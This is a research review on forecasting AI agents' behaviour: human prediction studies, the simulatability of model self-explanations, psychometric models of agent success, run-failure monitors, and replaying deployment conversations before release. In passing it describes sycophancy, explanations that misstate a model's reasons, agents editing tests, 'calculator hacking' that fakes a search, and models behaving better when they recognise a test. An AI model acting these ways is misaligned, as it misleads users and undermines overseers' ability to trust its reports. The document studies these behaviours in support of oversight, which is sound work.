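### Does experience help?

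Using AI more often doesn't seem to make people better at predicting it. A study by He and colleagues found no evidence that frequent users forecast GPT-4o's choices more accurately, or that they projected their own preferences onto it much less. People who took longer over their forecasts didn't project much less either. However, these comparisons are between people who already differed in many ways, and people rarely learn from ordinary use how a chatbot would divide money with a stranger.

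Experience can teach people about a behaviour only if they notice it. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems using two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. They largely failed to notice the sycophancy, and those who had used language models more were no more likely to notice it. One participant saw that one chatbot warned of mistakes while the other approved of every idea, but thought the wording of the questions might explain the difference. Another rated the less sycophantic chatbot as unreliable because it had contradicted a mistaken theory.

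Popowski and colleagues' results are more encouraging, since their participants learned some rules after only brief practice with feedback. But every participant received feedback, so the experiment can't show how much it helped. Even with feedback, accuracy stayed near chance for most of the algorithms that broke one of the three conditions.

### What an agent will do next

There seem to be no published experiments in which people forecast a language-model agent's actions during a task. The closest studies concern agents in games. Kandul and colleagues cite work by Anderson and colleagues (2019) on a real-time strategy game, where people predicted an AI's behaviour much less accurately than in simple image classification.

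An experiment to measure how well people predict an agent's behavior would show participants a task, the agent's tools and its trajectory up to some point. Participants would then give separate probabilities for the agent's next action, for specific later actions such as deleting a file, and for final success.

As when measuring self-prediction, the experimenter would restart the agent many times from the same point. Suppose a participant gives a 10% chance that the agent will edit the test, and it does so in 6 of 20 restarts. The squared error against the observed rate is (0.3 − 0.1)² = 0.04. About 0.01 of that could come from having only 20 restarts, so the forecast was clearly too low. The experimenter could not have learned this from one run.

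To measure projection, the study would also ask participants what they would do in the agent's place. Half should answer before forecasting and half afterwards, to check whether thinking about their own choice changes the forecast. Another group could forecast what a human worker would do at the same point, and the study could score those forecasts against recordings of human workers.

A study should also test the effect of feedback by randomly choosing half the participants to see what the agent did after each practice forecast. Everyone would then forecast the agent's actions on new tasks, some similar to the practice tasks and some different. If feedback improved forecasts only on the similar tasks, participants would have learned something about those tasks but little about the agent.

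The number of situations matters as much as the number of participants. Testing a thousand people on the same ten situations shows precisely how hard those situations are to predict, but reveals little about the agent's other work. The choice of situations also affects what participants learn to expect. If an agent deletes files in 1% of its runs but half the practice examples show deletions, participants will expect deletions far too often. The practice examples should include deletions about as often as they occur, or the experimenter should tell participants the true rate.

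## Do a model's explanations make it easier to predict?

Popowski and colleagues found that people predict an algorithm well once they have worked out its rule. A language model's explanations of its answers can supply such a rule. If a model rejects a loan application and explains that the applicant earns too little, a reader will expect it to accept a similar applicant who earns more. But if income did not drive the decision, the explanation misleads the reader.

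### Forecasting the answer to a changed question

Researchers test explanations by their counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an observer who has seen a model's answer and explanation can predict its answer to a changed question. The observer may be a person or another model, called a simulator. An imaginary example shows the steps:

1. A model reads about a 45-year-old man with chest pain and normal test results. It answers that he doesn't have heart disease and explains that he is fairly young and his tests are normal.
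2. The researchers change the man's age to 65 and leave everything else the same.
3. An observer sees the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, but not the explanation. The observer forecasts that the model will answer no again.
4. The observer reads the explanation, notices that it mentions age, and now forecasts yes.
5. The model answers the changed question in a separate conversation. It answers yes, so the explanation has turned a wrong forecast into a right one.

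The benefit of the explanations is the observer's accuracy with them minus the observer's accuracy without them, measured over many questions. We subtract the second number because an observer who always expects the model to repeat its answer will often be right without explanations.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide this benefit by the largest one possible:

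normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, the normalised gain is 10/30, or 33%. If they raise it from 90% to 95%, the increase is half as large, but the normalised gain is 50% because the explanations removed half the remaining errors. Without normalisation, explanations would look less useful whenever a model was already easy to predict. A negative value means the explanations made forecasts worse. However, the measure becomes noisy when the observer makes few errors without explanations.

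The changed question also has to stay close to the original. Mayne and colleagues cite an example in which a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains its answer by comparing their weights. The observer must then predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill. The explanation doesn't help, because it doesn't include the weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

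### Decisions with two possible answers

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each question, such as whether a patient has diabetes or an employee will soon leave, had two possible answers and came from one of seven public datasets. They made 7,000 pairs, each with an original question and a changed one, which was usually another real record that differed in at most two features. Five models acted as observers. Some were also among the 18 tested, and none was among the strongest available.

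Overall, every model's explanations raised the observers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (a normalised gain of 11.0% to 36.5%). The average gain ranged from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes, and some models' explanations did not help or lowered accuracy on some datasets. Larger Qwen models gave more helpful explanations than smaller ones, but the commercial models showed no clear trend.

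Mayne and colleagues estimated the noise ceiling by sampling two models repeatedly and calculating how well an observer could do by always predicting the model's most likely answer. The highest possible normalised gain was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B. The measured gains from explanations were 35.6% and 34.9%, or about 46% and 38% of those maximums.

In 6–15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong forecast after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on and said it did so on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who believed the stated principle would have expected it to drive on again.

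When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the person's education or occupation had changed than if their sex, race or age had. We would expect the opposite if the models were mainly hiding their use of sensitive information. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most of the misleading explanations occur because models have difficulty describing how they weigh relevant facts.

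### People gain confidence but little accuracy

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested both people and models as observers. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B answered yes/no questions that required some general knowledge, and explained their answers. The researchers then changed the questions in seven ways. In three, a language model wrote a new question. The other four were replacing a term with a related one, swapping a word such as "all" for "some", reversing an assumption, and adding a fact.

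Explanations raised a weaker model judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and a stronger judge's by about 15. The stronger judge made better forecasts without them, so it had less room to improve. The judges could decline to forecast. Declining apparently counted as an error, since the weaker judge scored only 40.5% on one set of yes/no questions, where guessing would get about half right. If so, some of the gain may come from judges becoming more willing to guess.

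The 28 human volunteers forecast GPT-4's answers correctly 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them. The difference is 14 forecasts out of 700, which may well be chance. Yet their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that increase may come from seeing each question twice, first without the explanation and then with it. Even so, explanations that make people much more confident but hardly more accurate could lead them to rely on a model too much.

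The volunteers' comments suggest that explanations helped when they gave a criterion that people could apply to the changed question. For example, one of GPT-4's explanations included a programme that provides free school lunches to eligible students, which helped a volunteer predict its answer about how many students are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations were persuasive but irrelevant. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

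The model judge agreed with people's forecasts only about 60% of the time, so a large gain for a simulator is weak evidence that people would benefit too.

### Explaining unexpected behaviour

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found that models' ordinary explanations did not make their behaviour easier to predict. To study behaviour that nobody had planned to test, they had an investigating model read 30 responses to each prompt, pick out something unexpected and edit the prompt to find the cause. Most of the prompts came from real users.

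In one case, parameter names apparently caused Gemma 3 27B to misdescribe a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma said it returns numbers from 2 to 9. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed max and min to a and b.

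Karvonen and colleagues asked two Qwen models why they had behaved in unexpected ways. Five simulators, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, then forecast whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if its frequency rose or fell by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the difference was at most 15 points. The simulators did no better with the explanations than with the transcript alone.

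The researchers then trained the Qwen models on the investigator's reports, which listed the causes of each behaviour and the edits that had revealed them. The trained models' explanations helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate. The explanations confidently gave specific causes that were often wrong. For example, if an explanation pointed to the right forecast 65% of the time, following it would help an observer who would otherwise be right 55% of the time but hurt one who would be right 75% of the time.

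A visible chain of thought can also miss the cause of a model's choice. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was first on the list, the model always picked it and described it as a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

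Tools that describe a model's internal activity did not help either. Opus 4.8 forecast the effects of edits on Gemma's behaviour with an AUROC of 0.814 from the transcript alone, and between 0.808 and 0.812 when it also had one of three such tools. One of the tools writes descriptions in plain language, but its descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only 3 of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour.

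### Why the experiments disagree

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Mayne and colleagues' because the questions differ. A patient record contains only a few features, so an explanation that names two or three of them covers many of the possible changes to the record. In an open-ended prompt, almost any word could matter. The investigator also selected behaviour because it was unexpected, so a model's usual reasons are less likely to cover it. Explanations may therefore help people predict routine decisions but not the strange failures they most need to foresee.

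Training results also depend on the type of question. Many experiments plant a hint in a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and test whether the model's explanation mentions the hint's influence. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) trains models to reason in a way that lets a simulator predict their answers to changed questions. Karvonen and colleagues report that this training produced an improvement of 35 percentage points on questions with planted hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

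The observer's strength explains less of the disagreement. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that stronger observers might learn more from explanations, or gain less because they predict better without them. But in Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, ordinary explanations didn't help even the weaker observers.

### Knowledge of the model or of the task

An explanation can improve a forecast just by giving the observer facts about the topic, which would help predict any competent model. To separate this effect from what an explanation reveals about its own model, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The first two columns of figures show the normalised gain, and the last is calculated from them.

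| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

Models' own explanations were better in every family, and the differences are small but too consistent to be chance. Without explanations, the observers were wrong on roughly 30% of questions, so the advantage of a model's own explanation is about one more correct forecast in a hundred.

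Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have privileged access to knowledge about themselves. But the other models were explaining their own answers and, as in Naphade and colleagues' comparison, had no record of the first model's behaviour.

Even a real advantage wouldn't prove that a model can observe its own reasoning. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that a model can predict its own answer by computing that answer internally and reading off the result. Similarly, a model that gives a lot of weight to age may mention age in its explanations because the same associations shape its decisions and its explanations, even if it has no insight into how it decided.

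A later paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), also found that most of the benefit carries over to other models. Three models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and a judge forecast their answers to different questions about the same passages. When the judge saw Llama 3 8B's chain of thought, the share of Llama's answers it forecast exactly right rose by 24.0 percentage points. The same chains of thought raised that share for the other two models by 18.2 points on average, about three quarters as much.

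Some of these chains of thought nearly revealed the second answer. In one case, the judge had to forecast a model's answer to a question about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The model's reasoning included the point that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, so the judge correctly forecast that the model would give no date. Short explanations written after the answer improved forecasts by only 3 to 4 points. In the earlier experiment with yes/no questions, the two kinds of explanation had helped about equally.

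Simulators may also ignore an explanation and solve the task themselves. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* using text classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's profession from a biography. The explanations came from analyses of the classifier or from another language model, so they weren't self-explanations. The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not use reasoning.

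The classifier got half the test cases wrong, so a simulator that always gave the right label would have matched it only 50% of the time. Yet on several datasets, simulators that saw only the task and the class names matched it more than 70% of the time, so they must have reproduced at least 40% of its errors. Explanations did little to improve the scores. One method described the classifier's "dentist" class with words such as "teeth", and another with words such as "professor", but both led to the same average score on a set of medical professions.

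Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1" prevents this shortcut but creates another. The simulator has to work out what each label means, so the best explanation was one that revealed the hidden name and gave no information about how the classifier makes decisions.

These two problems bias the measured gain in opposite directions. A simulator that solves the task itself does so with or without the explanation, which hides any value the explanation has. An explanation that leaks facts about the task raises the gain even if it reveals nothing about the model. Comparing explanations from different models, as Mayne and colleagues did, corrects for the leak but not for a simulator that ignores the explanation.

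Karvonen and colleagues also tested for model-specific knowledge. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and trained each on the same amount of data about the other model. Neither predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. Li and colleagues had earlier found such an advantage with the same two models when the only edit was to remove a planted hint. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or may need more training data when the questions are more varied. Their result agrees with Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models' forecasts about themselves are largely generic.

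### Plans with several steps

Hardly any of this evidence concerns agents. About 9% of the prompts in the main collection used by Karvonen and colleagues came from agent transcripts. In one of these transcripts, a user asked a model with tools for the streaming site Twitch what kinds of goals streamers set. The model looked up the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and it stopped doing so when the researchers changed that setting. Predicting an error like this in a single tool call is much easier than predicting how an agent will carry out a long plan.

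*From Control to Foresight* (2026) proposes that agents show users several simulated trajectories, with their risks and trade-offs, before they act. But there appear to be no published experiments on whether an agent's explanation of its plan helps an observer predict what it will do if circumstances change. For example, the office assistant might explain that it will check the calendar for clashes before booking Dana's meeting. An observer would expect the assistant not to book anything if the calendar fails to load, but it might do so anyway.

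The normalised gain would also need a small change for agents. Their behaviour varies between runs, so the improvement should be divided by the largest improvement possible, not by the original error. Suppose the assistant books the meeting in 30% of runs when the calendar fails, and its explanation lowers an observer's forecast of this from 90% to 40%. The expected Brier score falls from 0.57 to 0.22. The usual formula divides this improvement by the original error, which gives 61%. But even a perfect forecast of 30% would score 0.21, so the explanation produced 97% of the possible improvement.

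## How well do other models and statistical predictors do?

A forecaster can also learn from an agent's past results without asking the agent anything. Researchers run the agent on many tasks, record which ones it solves, and train a separate model, called an assessor, to estimate the agent's chance of solving a new task from the task's description.

Pacchiardi and colleagues trained twelve assessors for each of 41 language models, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. The assessors saw only a numerical representation of each question's text. Most of the 492 model-assessor pairs did little better than chance, and the best had AUROCs near 0.7. The assessors were even less useful on BIG-Bench Hard, whose questions are unlike those in the training data. The study used simple assessors and single answers, and did not test agents.

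### Ability minus difficulty

An assessor trained on one system's results learns nothing from the results of others. Item response theory, which comes from the design of school exams, pools the results of many test-takers. It gives each agent one number for ability, θ, and each task one number for difficulty, β. The chance of success depends only on the difference:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

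| | Easy task (β = −1) | Medium task (β = 0) | Hard task (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent (θ = 0) | 73% | 50% | 12% |
| Stronger agent (θ = 2) | 95% | 88% | 50% |

The formula assumes that all agents find the same tasks hard, so it can't describe two agents when one is good with databases but bad with web browsers and the other has the opposite strengths.

The standard method also needs results for every agent and task it makes forecasts about. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, extended it to coding tasks that no agent had attempted. They estimated task difficulties from published results, then trained a linear model to predict a task's difficulty from its description, code repository, tests and reference solution. Some of the inputs were a language model's grades of the task, such as how much specialist knowledge it requires.

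The table gives the AUROC on unseen tasks. The baseline ignores the task and forecasts each agent's average success rate. The upper bound is the same kind of model fitted to all the results, including those it has to forecast. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of the possible improvement that the task features achieved.

| Benchmark | Baseline | With task features | Upper bound | Share of possible gain |
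|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 | 54% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 | 41% |
| GSO (making programs faster) | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 | 35% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 | 30% |

Benchmark designers have a reference solution for each task, but someone who wants an agent to fix a new bug does not. When a language model graded only the problem statement, the AUROC was 0.786 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.710 on GSO, the latter no better than the baseline.

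The baseline scores well above 0.5 because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. If a success and a failure come from different agents, knowing which agent is better is often enough to rank the success above the failure. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) measured this effect on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, attempted by 497 combinations of model and scaffold. A predictor that gave every task the same difficulty had an AUROC of 0.715. Giving all tasks in a benchmark that benchmark's average difficulty raised the AUROC to 0.806.

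They therefore tested whether a predictor could rank the tasks within each benchmark by difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first wrote out its reasoning about each task. Other language models then read this text, and the predictor combined their uncertainty about each next word with other features. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the fitted difficulties, compared with 0.09 for the length of the task description. On benchmarks missing from the training data, the correlation fell to 0.23. If predicted and fitted difficulties both roughly follow a bell curve, the predictor orders about 64% of pairs of tasks correctly on familiar benchmarks and 58% on new ones. This accuracy is modest, but Krsteski and Meyer estimate that the predictor uses 25 times fewer tokens than running each task ten times.

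### Forecasts for new agents

Ge and colleagues also made forecasts for combinations of model and scaffold that nobody had tested together. They split an agent's ability into two parts and added them up:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_model + θ_scaffold − β))

If a model has an ability of 1.2 and a task has a difficulty of 1, a scaffold worth 0.3 gives a 62% chance of success, while one worth −0.7 gives 38%. The AUROC for untested combinations was 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Using each task's average success rate among other agents as the forecast gave 0.852 and 0.839, so most of this accuracy comes from knowing which tasks are hard.

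The method can't make forecasts for a model or scaffold that is missing from the data. Ge and colleagues also warn that adding the model's and scaffold's contributions may become less accurate as companies train models to work with particular scaffolds. For now, the sum is a good first estimate of a new combination's ability. It was about as accurate, before the combination had attempted any task, as an estimate based on ten randomly chosen tasks.

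### A hard task or a failing run?

Hathidara's tests of self-prediction showed that recognising a hard task is different from recognising a failing run. Researchers have built monitors that follow a run and forecast its result, and they often report AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) argue that these scores may reflect the difficulty of the tasks rather than anything in the run. They point out that the predictor in *Agent Psychometrics* reached an AUROC of 0.841 without seeing any part of a run.

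In one example, an agent attempted two Django tasks ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. A predictor that doesn't use data from the individual runs forecasts a 90% chance of success for every attempt at the first task and 10% for every attempt at the second. We calculate the AUROC by comparing each of the ten successes with each of the ten failures.

| Successful run | Failed run | Pairs | Points (1 if the success has the higher forecast, ½ for a tie) |
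|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | Hard task | 81 | 81 |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 | 4.5 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 | 4.5 |
| Hard task | Easy task | 1 | 0 |
| All | | 100 | 90 |

The pooled AUROC, which compares all runs with each other, is 0.90. The within-task AUROC, which uses only the 18 pairs of runs from the same task, is 0.5. In general, if w is the share of pairs that come from the same task and the same agent, then

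pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × AUROC of all other pairs

In the example, w is 0.18. It shrinks as the number of tasks grows, and it was below 0.0007 in the coding data that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined. A monitor's ability to recognise a failing run therefore has almost no effect on its pooled score.

Their largest dataset contains about 80,000 runs of three Llama models on coding tasks.

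| What the predictor knows | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns of the run | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Only how often the model failed this task in other runs | 0.95 | 0.50 |

For the stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the within-task AUROC stayed at about 0.5 for the first 20 turns. Published monitors did no better early on. One of them, EarlyEval, had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had acted. Predictors based on the model's internal activity averaged 0.51 within tasks, although the same activity could be used to identify the agent's code repository almost perfectly.

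Some monitors also score higher because their tests use information that nobody has during a run. Testing a monitor a quarter of the way through each run requires knowing how long the run will last, and run length is correlated with failure. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that one monitor had an AUROC of 0.63 when tested this way and 0.57 when tested after a fixed number of turns.

In another comparison, which covered 17 models on a different benchmark, failing runs were harder to recognise in more capable models. The correlation between capability and within-task AUROC was −0.66, and one of the two strongest models had an AUROC of 0.44, which is below chance. But each model's AUROC is a rough estimate, because the data included only 1,000 pairs of runs from the same model and task, or about 59 per model.

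Forecasts of a task's difficulty can still help an agent solve more tasks with the same number of tokens. In a simulation based on recorded runs, an agent had two million tokens to solve as many of 500 tasks as possible. It solved 53 when it took the tasks in turn, and 162 when it favoured tasks that needed few tokens and that another model had often solved. The simulation relied on each task's true average token count, which a real user wouldn't know in advance. In similar tests with a second model, stopping runs that a monitor predicted would fail brought no further gain. For early stopping to help there, the monitor would have needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93. Choosing easier tasks doesn't help a user who needs one particular task done.

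### Forecasts from partial runs

A predictor has more information to use once runs of the same task diverge. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, recorded 50 runs per task for three models on τ²-bench, BFCL (function calling) and AgentClinic (medical diagnosis). They kept only tasks that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed.

The predictor Precog-RM first converts every action and observation into an embedding. A small neural network then turns the whole sequence into one point. To make a forecast, the predictor needs a few finished runs of the same task whose results are known. It averages the points of the successful and failed runs separately, then checks which average is closer to the new run's point. Given complete runs, it had within-task AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.95, so an agent's actions and what its tools return contain a lot of information about the result.

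Gill and colleagues trained another version on incomplete runs and let it stop a run once it was at least 90% confident of the result. It stopped 45% of the runs on τ²-bench and was right about 84% of those. On BFCL, it stopped 37% and was right about 90%. With a threshold of 80%, its accuracy fell to 74% on τ²-bench and 77% on BFCL. It was overconfident at that threshold, since a well-calibrated forecaster would have been right at least 80% of the time. On AgentClinic, its forecasts were close to chance at every threshold. These accuracies can be high simply because most runs of a task end the same way.

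The forecasts also came fairly late. Stopping 45% of the τ²-bench runs saved 20% of all steps, so if those runs were of average length, the predictor stopped them a little past halfway. This late timing helps explain why the results are better than those for monitors that see only the first five turns, and it fits Lee's finding that failed and successful runs differ mainly in their second half. The types of task and the use of labelled runs may account for the rest of the difference in results.

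Precog-RM worked nearly as well for models that were not in its training data, but on a new benchmark it did no better than an untrained network. It also needs labelled runs of the same task, so it suits developers who train agents by running each task many times, but not customers with new requests, who have no earlier runs to compare. In one such training experiment, stopping runs early cut the computation used by 47%, although the agent improved only 78% as much as it would have with full training.

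### Finding agents that act alike

Forecasting behavior requires more than one number per agent. In Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, the best predictor of a model's behavior was the measured behavior of other models. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to choose those other models by finding similar ones without running them.

They start with a set of recorded trajectories. At each step, they show a model what had happened so far and calculate how probable the model considers the action that was recorded next. They take the logarithm of each probability and subtract the model's average, which removes differences in overall confidence. The resulting list of numbers gives the model's position on the map. For two models i and j and M recorded steps, the distance is

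D = √( (1/M) × Σ (zᵢ − zⱼ)² )

where z is the adjusted logarithm at each step. Suppose three models assign these probabilities to three recorded actions:

| Model | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Model B gives every action half the probability that A does, so the distance between them is 0. Model C ranks the actions in the opposite order, and its distance from A is 1.70.

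Fujikawa and colleagues tested whether these distances also hold when the models act for themselves, since each model then gets into different situations. They ran eight models in the household game ALFWorld and measured how much their trajectories differed. The distances on the map put the 28 pairs of models in almost the same order as the measured differences (a rank correlation of 0.95), but exaggerated the differences by a median factor of 7.5.

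They then placed 100 models on the map, all in the same simple scaffold, and predicted each model's success rate on new ALFWorld tasks from its neighbours. The typical error was 9 percentage points. The predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the true rates, compared with 0.63 for predictions from model size. The advantage over size was smaller or absent in other environments, and size was the better predictor on MiniWoB++, a set of web tasks.

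Neighbours also acted alike. In ALFWorld, the action sequences of a model's five nearest neighbours were closer to its own than those of the remaining models were, by 0.88 standard deviations in edit distance. The gap was 0.65 for the five models with the most similar success rates. It was still 0.60 when only neighbours from other model families counted, so the effect didn't come only from models made by the same company.

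An observer who knows one agent well could therefore use the map to judge which others will probably behave similarly, though this is less exact than forecasting their next action. The resemblance disappears after about the thirtieth neighbour. Fujikawa and colleagues ran each model only once per task, so they could not compare the differences between models with the variation between runs of one model. The method requires a model's probabilities for a given text, which many commercial services don't provide. It also can't detect differences that appear only in situations missing from the recorded trajectories, so a map built from household tasks reveals little about how an agent would act if it could delete a database.

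### Replaying conversations before release

A developer with records of how people use its current model can observe how a new one would respond in the same situations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The procedure has four steps:

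1. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. Another model checks each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast.
4. After the release, the same checks on real conversations show how accurate the forecast was.

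The forecasts for three releases had a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, with the rates in real use. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. But the correlation has the same weakness as a pooled AUROC. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so even a forecast that ignored the new model could correlate strongly with the real rates.

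The more informative comparisons are with OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that led earlier models to misbehave, and with a forecast that nothing would change. Among 13 cases in which a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12, while the difficult prompts did so in 7. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat the no-change forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It beat that forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed a lot, but in only 3 of the 9 where they had not. A developer can't know before the release which rates will change.

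The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The simulation's forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations using GPT-5.4 itself. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the simulated and real environments. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

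### Simulating tools

Tools make the environment harder to reproduce. A coding agent's next step depends on files and servers that have changed since the original conversation, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees' work with the coding agent Codex. The simulator had access to the original trajectory, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool calls, and read-only network services.

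A third model then tried to tell the simulated continuations from the real ones. It mistook the simulated version for the real one in 11.6% of cases without these aids and in 49.5%, close to chance, with all of them. When GPT-5.4 continued its own earlier work in this environment, it misbehaved about as often as it had in reality. These results are good evidence that the simulation is realistic, but they don't test a forecast for a new model. A new model may take a different route, which would make the original trajectory less useful to the simulator.

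### Tests that models recognise, and rare failures

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Replayed conversations largely avoid this problem because real people wrote them. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99–100% of conversations from traditional evaluations. In its private reasoning, it also considered how it was being monitored, but roughly as rarely in replayed conversations as in real ones. These measures depend on what a model writes, so they would miss a model that recognised a test without mentioning it.

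The size of the sample limits what a simulation can find. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including one. If it includes none, the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about three in a million, which would still allow 3,000 failures in a billion conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. That would not help with failures that depend on a new tool or ability, because people's conversations with the old model never call for it.

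## Does predictability rise or fall with capability?

If agents become harder to predict as they improve, forecasts based on earlier models will get worse over time. A more skilled agent may be harder to predict because it finds actions its observers would not have thought of. But a more capable agent may also contradict itself less, so an observer who has worked out its beliefs and goals could predict what it will do.

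### Unforeseen moves and foreseeable wins

The argument from skill has four steps:

1. An agent that is better at a task than its observer often chooses better actions than any the observer would find.
2. An observer who forecasts the next action by looking for the best one will then name the wrong action.
3. This happens more often as the agent's lead in skill grows.
4. An observer whose own skill stays the same therefore finds the agent's actions harder to foresee as the agent improves.

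The standard illustration comes from chess. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov plays better than an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G", if one can't predict either man's moves. A weak player guessing the next move can only pick the best one he sees, so he makes the same guess for both men. His belief in Kasparov's skill affects only his forecast of the result, in which he gives Kasparov a high probability of winning.

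This forecast works because the observer knows what Kasparov wants and trusts him to get it. Yudkowsky compares it to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict any of the turns, and doesn't need to know where the journey starts, but can be confident of reaching the airport.

Forecasts of an agent's actions can be far less accurate than forecasts of the outcome. Even an observer who could predict each of Kasparov's moves with 90% accuracy would get a sequence of 40 moves right only 1.5% of the time, assuming independent errors (0.9⁴⁰ = 0.015). The same observer would be almost certain that Kasparov would win.

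A commenter on the essay objects that none of this requires intelligence. A thermostat set to 20°C makes the room's temperature predictable, but nobody can tell when it will switch the heating on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. This is a good objection, because actions can be unpredictable for two reasons. One is that the surroundings are hard to predict, as with the thermostat, which follows a trivial rule. A coding agent's next step may likewise depend on a test result that nobody has seen yet, and an observer who sees the result may find the step obvious. The other reason is that the step depends on an idea the observer would not have had, and the argument from skill applies only to steps of this kind.

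### Would an equally strong predictor solve the problem?

The argument assumes an observer who is less skilled than the agent. Yudkowsky (2015) makes this explicit in *Cognitive uncontainability*, where he calls an agent uncontainable in a domain, relative to an observer, if the observer can't keep all the agent's possible strategies in mind or predict sharply what it can and can't do. For a novice, a top chess program is uncontainable on the board but not in the wider world, because the novice knows that it won't knock over the board.

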